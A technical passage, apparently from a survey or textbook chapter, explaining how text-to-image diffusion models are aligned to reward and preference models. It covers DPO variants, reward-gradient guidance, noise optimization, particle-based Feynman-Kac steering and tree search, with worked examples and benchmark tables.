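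Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared the gradient methods by fine-tuning one flow-matching model on ImageReward for roughly equal amounts of time. The scores below come from 1,000 new prompts, with deterministic sampling, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
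| DRaFT, K = 1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, K = 40 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Exact (continuous) adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint matching has the highest scores on all three quality measures, but its lead over DRaFT with K = 40 is small except on CLIPScore, and the two are equally diverse within the margin of error. DRaFT loses about a third less diversity at K = 40 than at K = 1. That may be partly because longer chains leave time for fewer updates, so the model stays closer to where it started. The clearer advantage of adjoint matching is that λ sets the balance between reward and diversity in advance, as described earlier.

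### From preference pairs to a loss

All these methods first need a reward model. According to Lai and colleagues, the usual reinforcement learning pipeline is unstable, needs freshly generated samples for every update, has to fit several large models in memory, and can let the generator exploit the reward model's flaws. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for language models, combines reward modeling and fine-tuning into one stage.

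Like centered reward distillation, DPO starts from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, c) = β · log( p*(x | c) / p(x | c) ) + β · log Z

Any reward function therefore corresponds to an ideal generator p*, and vice versa. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen image x_w and the rejected image x_l. Both images have the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel:

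P(x_w ≻ x_l | c) = σ( β · log( p*(x_w | c) / p(x_w | c) ) − β · log( p*(x_l | c) / p(x_l | c) ) )

DPO replaces the unknown p* with the generator being trained, p_θ, and minimizes −log P over the pairs. This is the same loss that trains a reward model, with the generator's log-probability ratio in place of the score.

For diffusion models, no one can compute these probabilities exactly. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, works around this in two moves, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) outlines. It considers the whole denoising path and uses Jensen's inequality to get an upper bound on the loss that involves only one random step at a time. Then it replaces the log-probability of that step with the ordinary denoising error. Let e_θ(x) be the squared error of the model in training when it predicts the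 noise added to image x, and e_ref(x) the error of the frozen original. The loss, in the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives, is

L = −log σ(−β T ω Δ), with Δ = [e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w)] − [e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l)]

where T is the number of steps and ω a weight for the noise level. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Suppose that βTω is 2,000 and that the original's error is 0.1000 on both images. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.0990 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.1005, then Δ = −0.0015 and the loss falls to 0.05.

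Each training step runs both models once on each of the two images, four network runs in total, and the gradient passes through a single denoising prediction per image. The step doesn't require image generation or a reward model.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the error rises to 0.1010 on the preferred image and to 0.1025 on the rejected one, Δ is again −0.0015 and the loss is again 0.05, even though the model has become worse at denoising both images. The Krea 2 team observed this in practice.

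### Preferences over the model's own denoising steps

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces D3PO, which avoids the approximation with denoising errors by treating each denoising step as an action with an exact probability, as DDPO does. The current model generates two images and a person picks one. Relative to the original model, training then makes each step toward the chosen image more likely and each step toward the other less likely. Updating step by step also saves memory. According to Yang and colleagues, handling the whole denoising path at once takes more than 100 GB, even with LoRA.

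As *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes, D3PO and Diffusion-DPO differ mainly in where they get the half-denoised images. D3PO takes them from the model's own sampling, so it has to store the path to each image. Diffusion-DPO makes them by adding noise to finished images, so it can use any existing collection of pairs. D3PO also shares a weakness with DDPO and Flow-GRPO, which is that it applies one judgment of the finished image to every step. Yang and colleagues used D3PO for problems that had no good reward model at the time, such as deformed hands.

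### Whether this removes the reward function

DPO removes the separate reward model, and with it a network whose pixel gradients the generator could exploit, but it keeps the reward. The derivation above shows that the trained generator itself defines a reward model, with the score β · log(p_θ/p). If the people who compared the images tended to choose saturated colors over correct counts, images with saturated colors also get higher implicit rewards. Yang and colleagues present this equivalence as an advantage, arguing that D3PO "effectively functions as the optimal reward model" trained on the same feedback.

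DPO also has a disadvantage when its set of pairs is fixed, because it gets no feedback on the new images that the generator produces during training. A reward model can score these and other images that didn't exist when people gave their judgments. Pick-a-Pic's pairs, for example, come from versions of Stable Diffusion up to early XL. A much better generator trained on them would learn which of two images people prefer when both are worse than its own.

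The obvious fix is to collect new pairs from the current model, but asking people to judge them every time is slow, so many researchers let a reward function choose the winner. *D-Fusion* (2025) uses CLIP instead of human judges, which allows several rounds of training on fresh images. It also constructs pairs that look alike but differ in how well they match the prompt, so that the model learns from that difference rather than from style. Yang and colleagues also used measurable objectives to label pairs in some of their experiments. In such pipelines, DPO is another way to optimize a reward function, but it uses only which image scored higher, not the scores themselves.

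In the comparison above by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, DPO lowered HPSv2 from 17.9 to 17.3 and PickScore from 18.2 to 17.9, and slightly reduced diversity. The test used one base model and was run by the inventors of a competing method, so it doesn't show that DPO generally fails. Developers of several released models use DPO or a variant of it.

### What makers of released models use

*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, gives the most detailed recent account. The company Krea published it in June 2026 with the weights of its text-to-image model. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the model on a small set of hand-picked images, then optimized it on preference pairs, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. An optional last stage trains a version that needs fewer denoising steps.

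The preference stage began with a large number of automatically constructed pairs, most of which included at least one image from the model's current version. The team then used only human judgments, made in house by people who knew the model's weaknesses. Plain DPO often widened the gap between preferred and rejected images by making both less likely. Lee, Millon and colleagues point out that this would be fine if both images were worse than what the model already produced, but often they weren't. The model drifted away from its pretraining, and fine-grained artifacts appeared. The team's variant, STPO, changes the DPO loss and adds a term to limit the drift.

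The reinforcement learning stage used a method in the style of GRPO with four rewards:

- a general aesthetic score, from a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs;
- a prompt-following score, for which a judge model checks a list of requirements written for each prompt;
- a score for the accuracy of lettering;
- a score from a model trained to detect structural errors such as extra fingers.

The team also tried scoring aesthetics with a vision-language model that compares two images, but the Bradley-Terry model balanced quality and speed better when scoring many images. During training they dropped prompts that were too easy or too hard, or whose images all scored about the same. They ran the whole stage without classifier-free guidance, as DiffusionNFT does, and users can still turn guidance on afterwards. The report gives no figures for how much the preference stage or the reinforcement learning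 stage improved the images.

The Chinese company Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 in the same order. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Uses Reinforcement Learning and Thinking Tokens to Better Understand Prompts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Tencent fine-tuned the model on human-annotated examples, applied DPO, and then used a reinforcement learning method called MixGRPO with unspecified reward models. This order makes practical sense because DPO can learn from images that the model can't yet produce, while reinforcement learning only works if the model already produces some good images.

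Not every model went through both stages. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes how the earlier FLUX.1 Krea was fine-tuned on hand-picked images, then trained on Krea's own preference data with TPO, another DPO variant. The developers found that carefully chosen sets of fewer than a million images worked better than larger ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained ByteDance's SeedEdit 3.0, an image editor built alongside Seedream 3.0, on a diffusion loss and a reward loss together, the combination ReFL introduced. Krea 2's checklist reward would be hard to use this way, because a judge's verdicts on separate requirements don't provide a smooth gradient.

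## Steering generation with the gradient of the reward

The methods in the previous section use reward gradients to change the generator's weights. These gradients can also steer the generation of a single image while the weights stay fixed. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered a diffusion model with an image classifier, and later methods replaced the classifier with other scoring functions.

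### Classifier guidance and the general update

Suppose we want the generator to draw a horse, and let y be the label "horse". By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

where the gradients are with respect to the noisy image xₜ. The first term on the right is the direction that makes xₜ more plausible as a noisy image. The generator already supplies it, because it equals −ε_θ / √(1 − ᾱₜ). The second term is the direction that makes a classifier more confident that xₜ shows a horse. Classifier guidance adds the two by changing the predicted noise to

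ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The sampler then takes its usual step with ε̂. According to *Generative Models* (2026), this makes images more realistic but noticeably less varied. It also requires a classifier that works on noisy images. Ho and Salimans point out that developers generally have to train a new classifier instead of using an existing one.

Classifier guidance is a special case of reward tilting, as Uehara and colleagues show. If the reward is r(x) = log p(y | x) and λ = 1, the reward-tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(y | x), which is the distribution of the base model's horses. The soft value of a noisy image is then log p(y | xₜ), exactly what a classifier trained on noisy images learns to predict. For any other reward, the update is

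ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · λ ∇Vₜ(xₜ)

The sampler removes the predicted noise, so the minus sign moves the image towards higher value. For a flow-matching model, the equivalent change is to subtract (t/(1 − t)) · λ∇Vₜ from the velocity. Adjoint matching trains the network to make this correction.

### The error of scoring the predicted clean image

The exact soft value is impractical to compute, so methods usually replace Vₜ(xₜ) with r(x̂₀), the reward of the predicted clean image. At each step the program computes x̂₀, decodes it, scores it, and backpropagates the gradient through the reward model, the decoder and the generator to xₜ. A well-known example is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), from 2022.

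*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes two approximations in this shortcut. The first replaces the soft value with the ordinary expected reward. The second replaces the expected reward with the reward of the average image, and these two quantities are equal in general only if the reward is linear.

For example, suppose a half-denoised image will become a dog facing left or a dog facing right. Let a single number stand for the finished image, −1 for left and +1 for right, so that numbers in between are blends of the two. Let the reward be x², which gives 1 to either clear dog and 0 to an even blend. Both possible outcomes score 1, so the soft value is 1 in every state. The shortcut gives something else:

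| Chance of facing right | x̂₀ | True soft value | Reward of x̂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |

The true gradient is zero because both dogs get the same reward. The shortcut's gradient instead pushes the image towards whichever dog is already more likely. If the base model draws seven right-facing dogs for every three left-facing ones, steering with the shortcut increases that majority. The error disappears as the outcome becomes certain, but the layout is fixed by then.

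*Diffusion Tree Sampling* tested values computed from the predicted clean image, using a model of simple two-dimensional data, and concluded that they are "essentially random" at high noise levels. Real images are much more complicated, so there is little reason to expect the values to be more accurate for them early in sampling.

A value network can avoid the blurred image by reading the noisy latent directly. One example is the stitched network described earlier, which joins part of a generator to part of a reward model. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* built one from HPSv3 that had an accuracy on HPSv2's preference pairs of 84.5% at a noise level of 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9, compared with 85.5% for the original HPSv3 on clean images. So a very noisy latent still contains much of the information that a reward model needs.

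The same paper used such networks to replace the shortcut in DPS on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. None of the runs optimized ImageReward, so it serves as a check. Unsteered images scored 0.95 on it.

| Reward used for steering | ImageReward with the shortcut | ImageReward with the value network |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The value network did better each time and halved peak memory, because the gradient doesn't pass through the decoder and the whole generator. Steering by CLIP still made the images much worse on this measure, so a better gradient doesn't make up for an unsuitable reward.

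### Universal guidance

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, kept the shortcut and added two procedures to make it work with almost any differentiable network. Their basic update, forward guidance, is the one above with an adjustable strength at each step. They found that it sometimes produced a realistic image that did not meet the user's requirement. Increasing the strength made sampling unstable, because the image moved away from realistic images faster than the denoiser could correct it.

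The first addition, backward guidance, asks what change to the predicted clean image would satisfy the requirement. It starts from x̂₀ and takes several gradient steps on the image itself to find a change Δ that improves the score. It then converts Δ into a change in the predicted noise:

ε̃ = ε̂ − √(ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)) · Δ

The gradient steps don't pass through the generator, so they take less computation than forward guidance.

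The second addition repeats each step. After moving from xₜ to xₜ₋₁, the sampler adds enough fresh noise to return to noise level t, and then denoises again with guidance. Over several repeats, the generator can repair damage caused by the guidance. Bansal and colleagues added this because, without it, many images had artifacts, and for complex requirements sometimes no guidance strength gave both realism and a good match.

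Forward guidance with repeated steps was enough to steer Stable Diffusion with a segmentation network, a face recognition network, an object detector and CLIP. In the CLIP test, the generator received an empty prompt, so the text came in only through CLIP, and each step was repeated eight times. The images looked comparable to those from ordinary prompting, but the evidence is a set of example pictures.

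In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the LAION aesthetic score on 51 animal prompts. Universal guidance raised the score by 26%, but FID (here the statistical distance from the model's ordinary output) was 74% higher than for unsteered images, and the CLIP match with the prompt was 3% lower.

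Their own method runs four images in parallel, pushes each along the reward gradient, and regularly continues the more promising ones. It raised the aesthetic score by 61% and FID by only 3%, and the images matched their prompts no less closely. But a second distance measure tripled, so the images had changed considerably. Most of the gain came from the gradient, since the same selection without it raised the score by only 8% with four images and 19% with forty.

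### Optimizing the noise

Another way to avoid scoring blurred images is to score only finished ones. With the weights and prompt fixed, the noise completely determines the image, so the sampler is a function M that turns noise z into an image M(z). We can generate an image, compute its reward, and carry the gradient all the way back to the noise:

z ← z + η · ∇_z r(M(z))

Here η is the step size. The program then generates the image again from the new noise and repeats. The result is one image with a high reward, not a sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

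*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. Earlier work had mostly used a deterministic sampler and optimized only the starting noise. Tang and colleagues used a random sampler and also optimized the noise it adds at every step, which gives finer control over the image and made the reward rise faster.

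Optimization can produce noise that random sampling never would, and the generator's predictions for such noise are unreliable. When Tang and colleagues optimized the brightness of a picture of a "black duck", the duck was white after 50 updates.

One safeguard is to control the length of the noise vector. In high dimensions, random Gaussian vectors nearly all have about the same length, √d for d numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, so its length is almost always close to 128. *ReNO* therefore adds the term

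K(z) = (d − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖² / 2

to the reward. This is the log-probability of the length, up to a constant, and it is highest at √(d − 1).

The right length isn't enough, though. A vector of 16,384 ones also has length 128, but no one would ever draw it at random. Tang and colleagues check for patterns like this by cutting the noise into pairs of numbers and computing the mean and covariance of the pairs. For real Gaussian noise, the mean should be near zero and the covariance near the identity matrix. Known inequalities give upper bounds on the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed, and the method adds the logarithms of these bounds to the reward as a penalty. It also runs the test on randomly shuffled copies, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise. With this penalty, brightness rose slightly more slowly and the animals matched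 their prompts better.

For learned rewards, the penalty mattered less, but it kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling while the method optimized the aesthetic score. The longest runs raised that score from 5.37 to 8.59. Choosing the best of many finished images reached only 6.53, even with more time, and fine-tuning with AlignProp reached 8.94. Each method was scored on the reward it optimized.

### Noise optimization without a reward gradient

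If the reward is a file size or comes from a commercial model that returns only a score, ∇r is missing. The sampler itself is still differentiable, so only the reward's part of the gradient has to be estimated. Tang and colleagues slightly perturb the noise with random vectors ξ, generate the resulting images, and average

(r(M(z + μξ)) − r(M(z))) · (M(z + μξ) − M(z))

where μ is the size of the perturbation. If a perturbed image scores higher, the estimate points towards it, and if it scores lower, the estimate points away. The program then carries this estimate back through the sampler with exact derivatives.

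They compared this with two simpler estimates on JPEG file size and on the aesthetic score, treating the gradient of the latter as unknown. Treating the sampler and reward together as a black box was the slowest. Adding random noise directly to the pixels worked poorly for the aesthetic score, probably because the predictor was scoring images unlike any in its training data. Of the three, their own estimate improved the fastest and reached the highest final scores, although the true gradient needed far fewer updates.

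### One-step generators

Backpropagating through 50 denoising steps is slow and can make the gradients explode. *ReNO* avoids this by using generators that produce an image in a single step, such as SD-Turbo and FLUX-schnell. It updates the starting noise 50 times and keeps the best-scoring image, which takes less than a minute per image. The reward is a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore. Optimizing CLIPScore alone made SD-Turbo's images match their prompts better but lowered their aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimizing all four rewards together improved the match more and raised the aesthetic score to 5.70.

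GenEval scores images with an object detector, so it tests the results independently of the reward. Noise optimization raised FLUX-schnell's score from 0.64 to 0.72, above the 0.68 that the larger-budget FLUX-dev scored without it. The counting score rose from 0.64 to 0.79, but the position score rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. The small gain in position fits the earlier finding that ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are no better than chance at detecting wrong positions. Crowd workers preferred the optimized SD-Turbo images to the original ones 77% of the time.

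Optimization also made images for the same prompt more varied, which is unusual for a method that maximizes a reward. Average similarity between images fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for SD-Turbo, though it was lower still, at 0.62, for 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1. One-step generators start with little variety, so optimization may not have the same effect on multi-step generators.

### Reusing a critic from reinforcement learning

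PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) train a critic on half-denoised latents and reuse it after training to steer generation.

The critic starts as a copy of the generator, with small added layers that output a single number. It receives the noisy latent, the denoising step and the prompt, and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the reward of the finished image. The critic trains alone for a short initial period, then both networks train together. The critic's predictions show which denoising steps increased the expected reward.

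Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with this critic gave a final reward of 0.391. Critics that scored reconstructed clean images gave between 0.332 and 0.361, even when the critic was HPSv2.1 itself. This is further evidence against scoring x̂₀, though it comes from training rather than steering.

During generation, the critic's gradient takes the place of the soft value's:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) − η √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇V_φ(xₜ, c, t)

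Here V_φ is the critic and η sets the steering strength. The critic predicts the ordinary expected reward, so even a perfect critic would not give exact samples from the reward-tilted distribution. It also predicts rewards for images from the fine-tuned generator, so it steers relative to that model, not the original one.

Liang and colleagues compared critic guidance with best-of-N and with a particle method, which copies or drops partly denoised images according to their scores. All the methods started from the fine-tuned models and used HPSv2.1 as the reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single critic-guided image scored higher than the best of N. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than the best of N but higher than the particle method and the unsteered model. Generating N critic-guided images and keeping the best gave the highest scores on both models.

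The critic had already learned this reward on this generator during fine-tuning, an advantage it would not have with a new reward. The comparison measured only the reward being optimized, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the images. A critic about as large as the generator also adds substantial computation to every step of generation.

### Steering a whole set of images

All these rewards score one image at a time, so they can't express a requirement about a set, such as an even mix of left-facing and right-facing dogs. Howard and Nüsken (2026), in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, replace r(x) with a reward R(q) for the whole distribution q of images. The objective is R(q) − KL(q ‖ p), and under mild conditions its optimum is

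q*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Ψ(x, q*))

where Ψ(x, q) measures how much R would change if q produced image x slightly more often. If R is just the average of an ordinary reward, Ψ is that reward and the formula gives the usual tilt. Otherwise q* appears on both sides, because the value of one more image depends on what the others look like.

Suppose the base model draws 10% of its dogs facing right, and the set reward is −5(s − 0.5)², where s is the share facing right. The tilt toward right-facing dogs is the derivative of the reward, 10(0.5 − s). It is 4 at the base model's share and shrinks as s approaches 0.5. The solution is s ≈ 0.34, where the tilt of about 1.6 multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by about 4.7.

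The algorithm generates many samples together. It moves each one along the gradient of Ψ, which depends on all the others, and uses weights to correct the remaining error. Howard and Nüsken tested it on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks, where they could calculate the correct answer. With gradients alone, the samples moved in the right direction, but their final distribution depended on the steering strength. Adding the weights made the samples match the target closely.

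They also applied the method to protein shapes, where laboratory measurements often describe a population of molecules. For HIV-1 protease, the base model produced 79% closed and 21% semi-open shapes, while experiments suggest 25% and 75%. Steering moved the proportions towards the experimental ones.

For images, Howard and Nüsken warn that the weighting step copies some samples and drops others, so the final set may contain several nearly identical pictures. They add that gradients alone may be enough when a user doesn't need to match an exact distribution.

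## Steering by generating candidates and keeping the best

A program can also steer without a reward gradient, by generating several candidates and using the reward only to choose among them. The simplest method is best-of-N, which generates N images for the same prompt from different starting noise, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Because it scores only finished images, it never has to score a blurred prediction of an unfinished one.

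The drawback is that the computation spent on the other N − 1 images is wasted. If the generator gets a prompt right with probability q, the chance that at least one of N images is right is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.1, four images give a 34% chance and 22 give 90%. For q = 0.01, four images give a 4% chance, and reaching 90% takes 230. Many failures are visible well before the last step. An image that shows two dogs instead of three halfway through will probably still show two at the end, but best-of-N finishes it anyway. Other methods try to spot such candidates early and spend the remaining network runs on better ones.

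### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues do this with a technique from rare-event simulation, called a Feynman-Kac interacting particle system. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw k samples of starting noise. Each one is the start of a particle, an image in progress.
2. Denoise every particle with the base model and a random sampler until the next checkpoint.
3. Compute each particle's predicted clean image and score it with the reward function.
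4. Turn the scores into a positive weight for each particle, called its potential G.
5. Draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to G. This copies promising particles and drops poor ones.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the images are finished.

Copies of a particle start out identical, but the sampler then adds different noise to each one, so they develop into different images. The number of particles stays at k, so the generator runs as often as it does for best-of-k. The extra computation is decoding and scoring the predicted images. Neighboring denoising steps barely change an image, so Singhal and colleagues resampled only every 20 steps in a 100-step run.

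The potentials have to satisfy one condition. Along every path from noise to image, their product must be

G_T · … · G₁ · G₀ = exp(λ r(x₀))

Resampling in proportion to G multiplies each path's probability by G, up to a constant, so after the last round each path's probability is proportional to its base probability times the product of its potentials. If that product is exp(λ r(x₀)), the distribution of finished images approaches the reward-tilted distribution p* as k goes to infinity. The intermediate scores don't have to be accurate for this, because later potentials make up for earlier errors. With only four particles, though, one bad early score can eliminate the best candidate, and later rounds can't bring it back.

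Many potentials meet the condition. One is the difference potential, exp(λ · (current score − previous score)). When we multiply these along a path, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the final reward, as long as the score before the first checkpoint counts as zero. Another is the max potential, exp(λ · highest score so far). The product of these would be too large, so the last potential divides out the earlier ones.

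### One round with four particles

Suppose four particles reach a checkpoint with the scores below. The last three columns give each particle's chance of being picked in a single draw.

| Particle | Previous score | Current score | Difference, λ = 2 | Max, λ = 2 | Max, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 21% | 47% | 94.6% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 37% | 26% | 4.7% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 17% | 17% | 0.6% |
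| D | −0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 10% | 0.03% |

With the max potential and λ = 2, the four draws might give A, A, B and C, so the sampler would drop D and continue with two copies of A. The difference potential gives the most weight to B, because B improved the most and A's lead already counted in the previous round.

At λ = 10, all four draws pick A about 80% of the time. Every finished image then descends from A, and the later this happens, the less the images can still differ. Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with the difference potential and measured diversity as the average squared distance between the images' CLIP vectors. Four independent images scored 0.286. Steering reduced this to 0.211 at λ = 2 and 0.106 at λ = 10, while the average GenEval score of all four images rose from 0.557 to 0.586 and 0.603, respectively.

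The max potential raised the average GenEval score further, to 0.633, but Singhal and colleagues found that it can reduce diversity more. They suggest that the difference potential does worse because ImageReward's scores lie between −2 and 2. A particle that gets close to 2 early has little room to improve, so the difference potential treats it like one stuck at a low score.

One way to preserve diversity is to resample only when the weights w have become very unequal. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw². It equals k when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the max potential in the table, it is 3.0 at λ = 2 and 1.1 at λ = 10. With a threshold of 2, the sampler would resample only at λ = 10.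 At λ = 2, all four particles would continue and carry their weights into the next round.

### Results with ImageReward

Singhal and colleagues published their main results in January 2025. They steered with ImageReward, four particles, λ = 10 and the max potential, and returned the particle with the highest final reward. GenEval and HPSv2 played no part in the steering. The results for SDXL were:

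| Method | Images generated per image returned | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 1 | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| SDXL fine-tuned with DPO | 1 | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| SDXL, best-of-4 | 4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
| SDXL, Feynman-Kac steering | 4 | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |
| DPO model, Feynman-Kac steering | 4 | 0.676 | 1.198 | 0.317 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that steering outperforms fine-tuning, but they compared the best of four images from the steered model with a single image from the fine-tuned one. Best-of-4 alone accounts for most of the improvement, 0.078 of the 0.092 that steering adds to SDXL's GenEval score. The last row shows that fine-tuning and steering can work together, but we can't tell how much resampling contributed without a best-of-4 result for the DPO model.

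Feynman-Kac steering's remaining advantage over best-of-4 is small and may not be reliable. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues ran both methods on SDXL with ImageReward in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (November 2026), and best-of-4 scored higher on GenEval, at 0.630 against 0.614. With one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, the standard error of a score near 0.63 is about 0.02, so chance could explain either difference.

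Resampling helps much more when the desired output is rare. Singhal and colleagues also steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language, to study rare, dangerous outputs. A classifier not used in the steering rated 1.9% of the model's ordinary outputs as toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to 10.8%, and Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles raised it to 48.3%. This fits the calculation above, in which best-of-N needs very many samples when q is small. SDXL already satisfies more than half of GenEval's prompts on the first try, so resampling has less to add there.

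Better intermediate scores also help. Singhal and colleagues used the max potential to steer an image model towards particular ImageNet classes. When they scored predicted clean images, a classifier gave the requested class an average probability of 0.65. This rose to 0.88 with a reward network trained on noisy images. Both versions also used reward gradients, so the better network improved the gradients as well as the resampling.

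### Choosing the best next step

*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVDD. At each denoising step, SVDD draws M possible next states from the current one, estimates the soft value V of each, and continues from only one. In theory, it should pick that state at random with probability proportional to exp(λV), which approximates the ideal denoising step. In practice, Li and colleagues usually take the state with the highest value, and they recommend an M between 5 and 20. The values come either from a trained network or from the reward of the predicted clean image.

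Li and colleagues designed SVDD for rewards without a usable gradient, such as physics simulations of how well a drug molecule binds to its target. They consider it much more efficient than best-of-N because it can estimate the final reward from unfinished states. The drawback for images is that all M candidates come from the same state and differ by only one small step. In the first few steps, when the layout forms, SVDD therefore chooses among nearly identical states using unreliable scores, and it keeps no other particles in case it chooses badly.

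### Combining particles with gradients

Feynman-Kac steering and SVDD usually propose new states with the base model alone, so they have to wait for chance to produce a good one. Gradient guidance moves towards high reward directly, but errors in the gradient distort the final distribution. Wu, Trippe and Naesseth (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, combined the two in the twisted diffusion sampler. It moves each particle with a guided step and then multiplies its weight by

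p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / τ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

where p is the probability of that step under the base model and τ its probability under the guided sampler. If guidance pushes a particle somewhere the base model would rarely go, this ratio is small and the particle is less likely to survive resampling. The correction is exact in the limit of many particles, and in tests the sampler improved on uncorrected guidance with as few as two.

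Singhal and colleagues tried gradients within their own method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward:

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| One image, no steering | 0.44 | 0.187 |
| One image, gradient guidance | 0.45 | 0.668 |
| Four particles, no gradient | 0.54 | 0.898 |
| Four particles with gradient guidance | 0.56 | 1.290 |

Using the gradient raised the reward a lot but hardly changed the GenEval score, with or without particles. As with fine-tuning, following a preference model's gradient raises that model's score more than it improves how accurately images match their prompts.

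### Tree search

All these methods discard their intermediate results once they have an image, and their early decisions still depend on blurred predictions. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* addresses both problems by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The nodes of the tree are partly denoised images, and each branch is a denoising step. Uehara and colleagues had suggested this direction a few months earlier.

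Each pass through the tree has four phases. In selection, the program starts at the root and repeatedly picks a branch with probability proportional to exp(λ × the branch's estimated value), until it reaches a node that can still take another branch. In expansion, it draws a new next state for that node from the base model. In rollout, it denoises that state to a finished image. In backup, it scores the image and updates the value of every node on the path, using the soft value recursion. For example, at λ = 1, a node whose two branches have values of 0 and 2 has an estimated soft value of 1.43. If a third branch leads to an image that scores 1, the estimate falls to 1.31.

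The values of very noisy states thus come from finished images, and they improve with every pass. Later passes also use fewer network runs, because they start from states that earlier passes have already denoised. If the reward is bounded, the distribution of the images converges to p* as the number of passes grows. Levy and colleagues use the method to design crystals. They also draw branches from a model conditioned on the desired property, and correct for this with the same ratio that the twisted diffusion sampler uses.

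A greedy version of the search, meant for users who want a single good image, always follows the highest-valued branch. In text-to-image generation, it matched the rewards of best-of-N with up to five times less computation. The comparison used the same reward that the search was optimizing.

Simpler search algorithms need no stored tree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, tested a depth-first search that works on one image at a time. If the score of the predicted clean image falls below a threshold set for that step, the program adds noise to return to an earlier noise level and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Difficult prompts therefore automatically get more attempts. On T2I-CompBench, this matched or outperformed best-of-N with up to half the computation. However, the search used the benchmark's own graders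 as its reward, so the result is good evidence of how efficiently it satisfies a given grader but weak evidence of image quality.

### Flow models and identical copies

Resampling depends on a random sampler. With the deterministic sampler of a flow model, two copies of a particle would develop into the same image. Zhang and colleagues also tested pruning, which avoids this problem by starting with more particles and gradually dropping the worst without copying the others.

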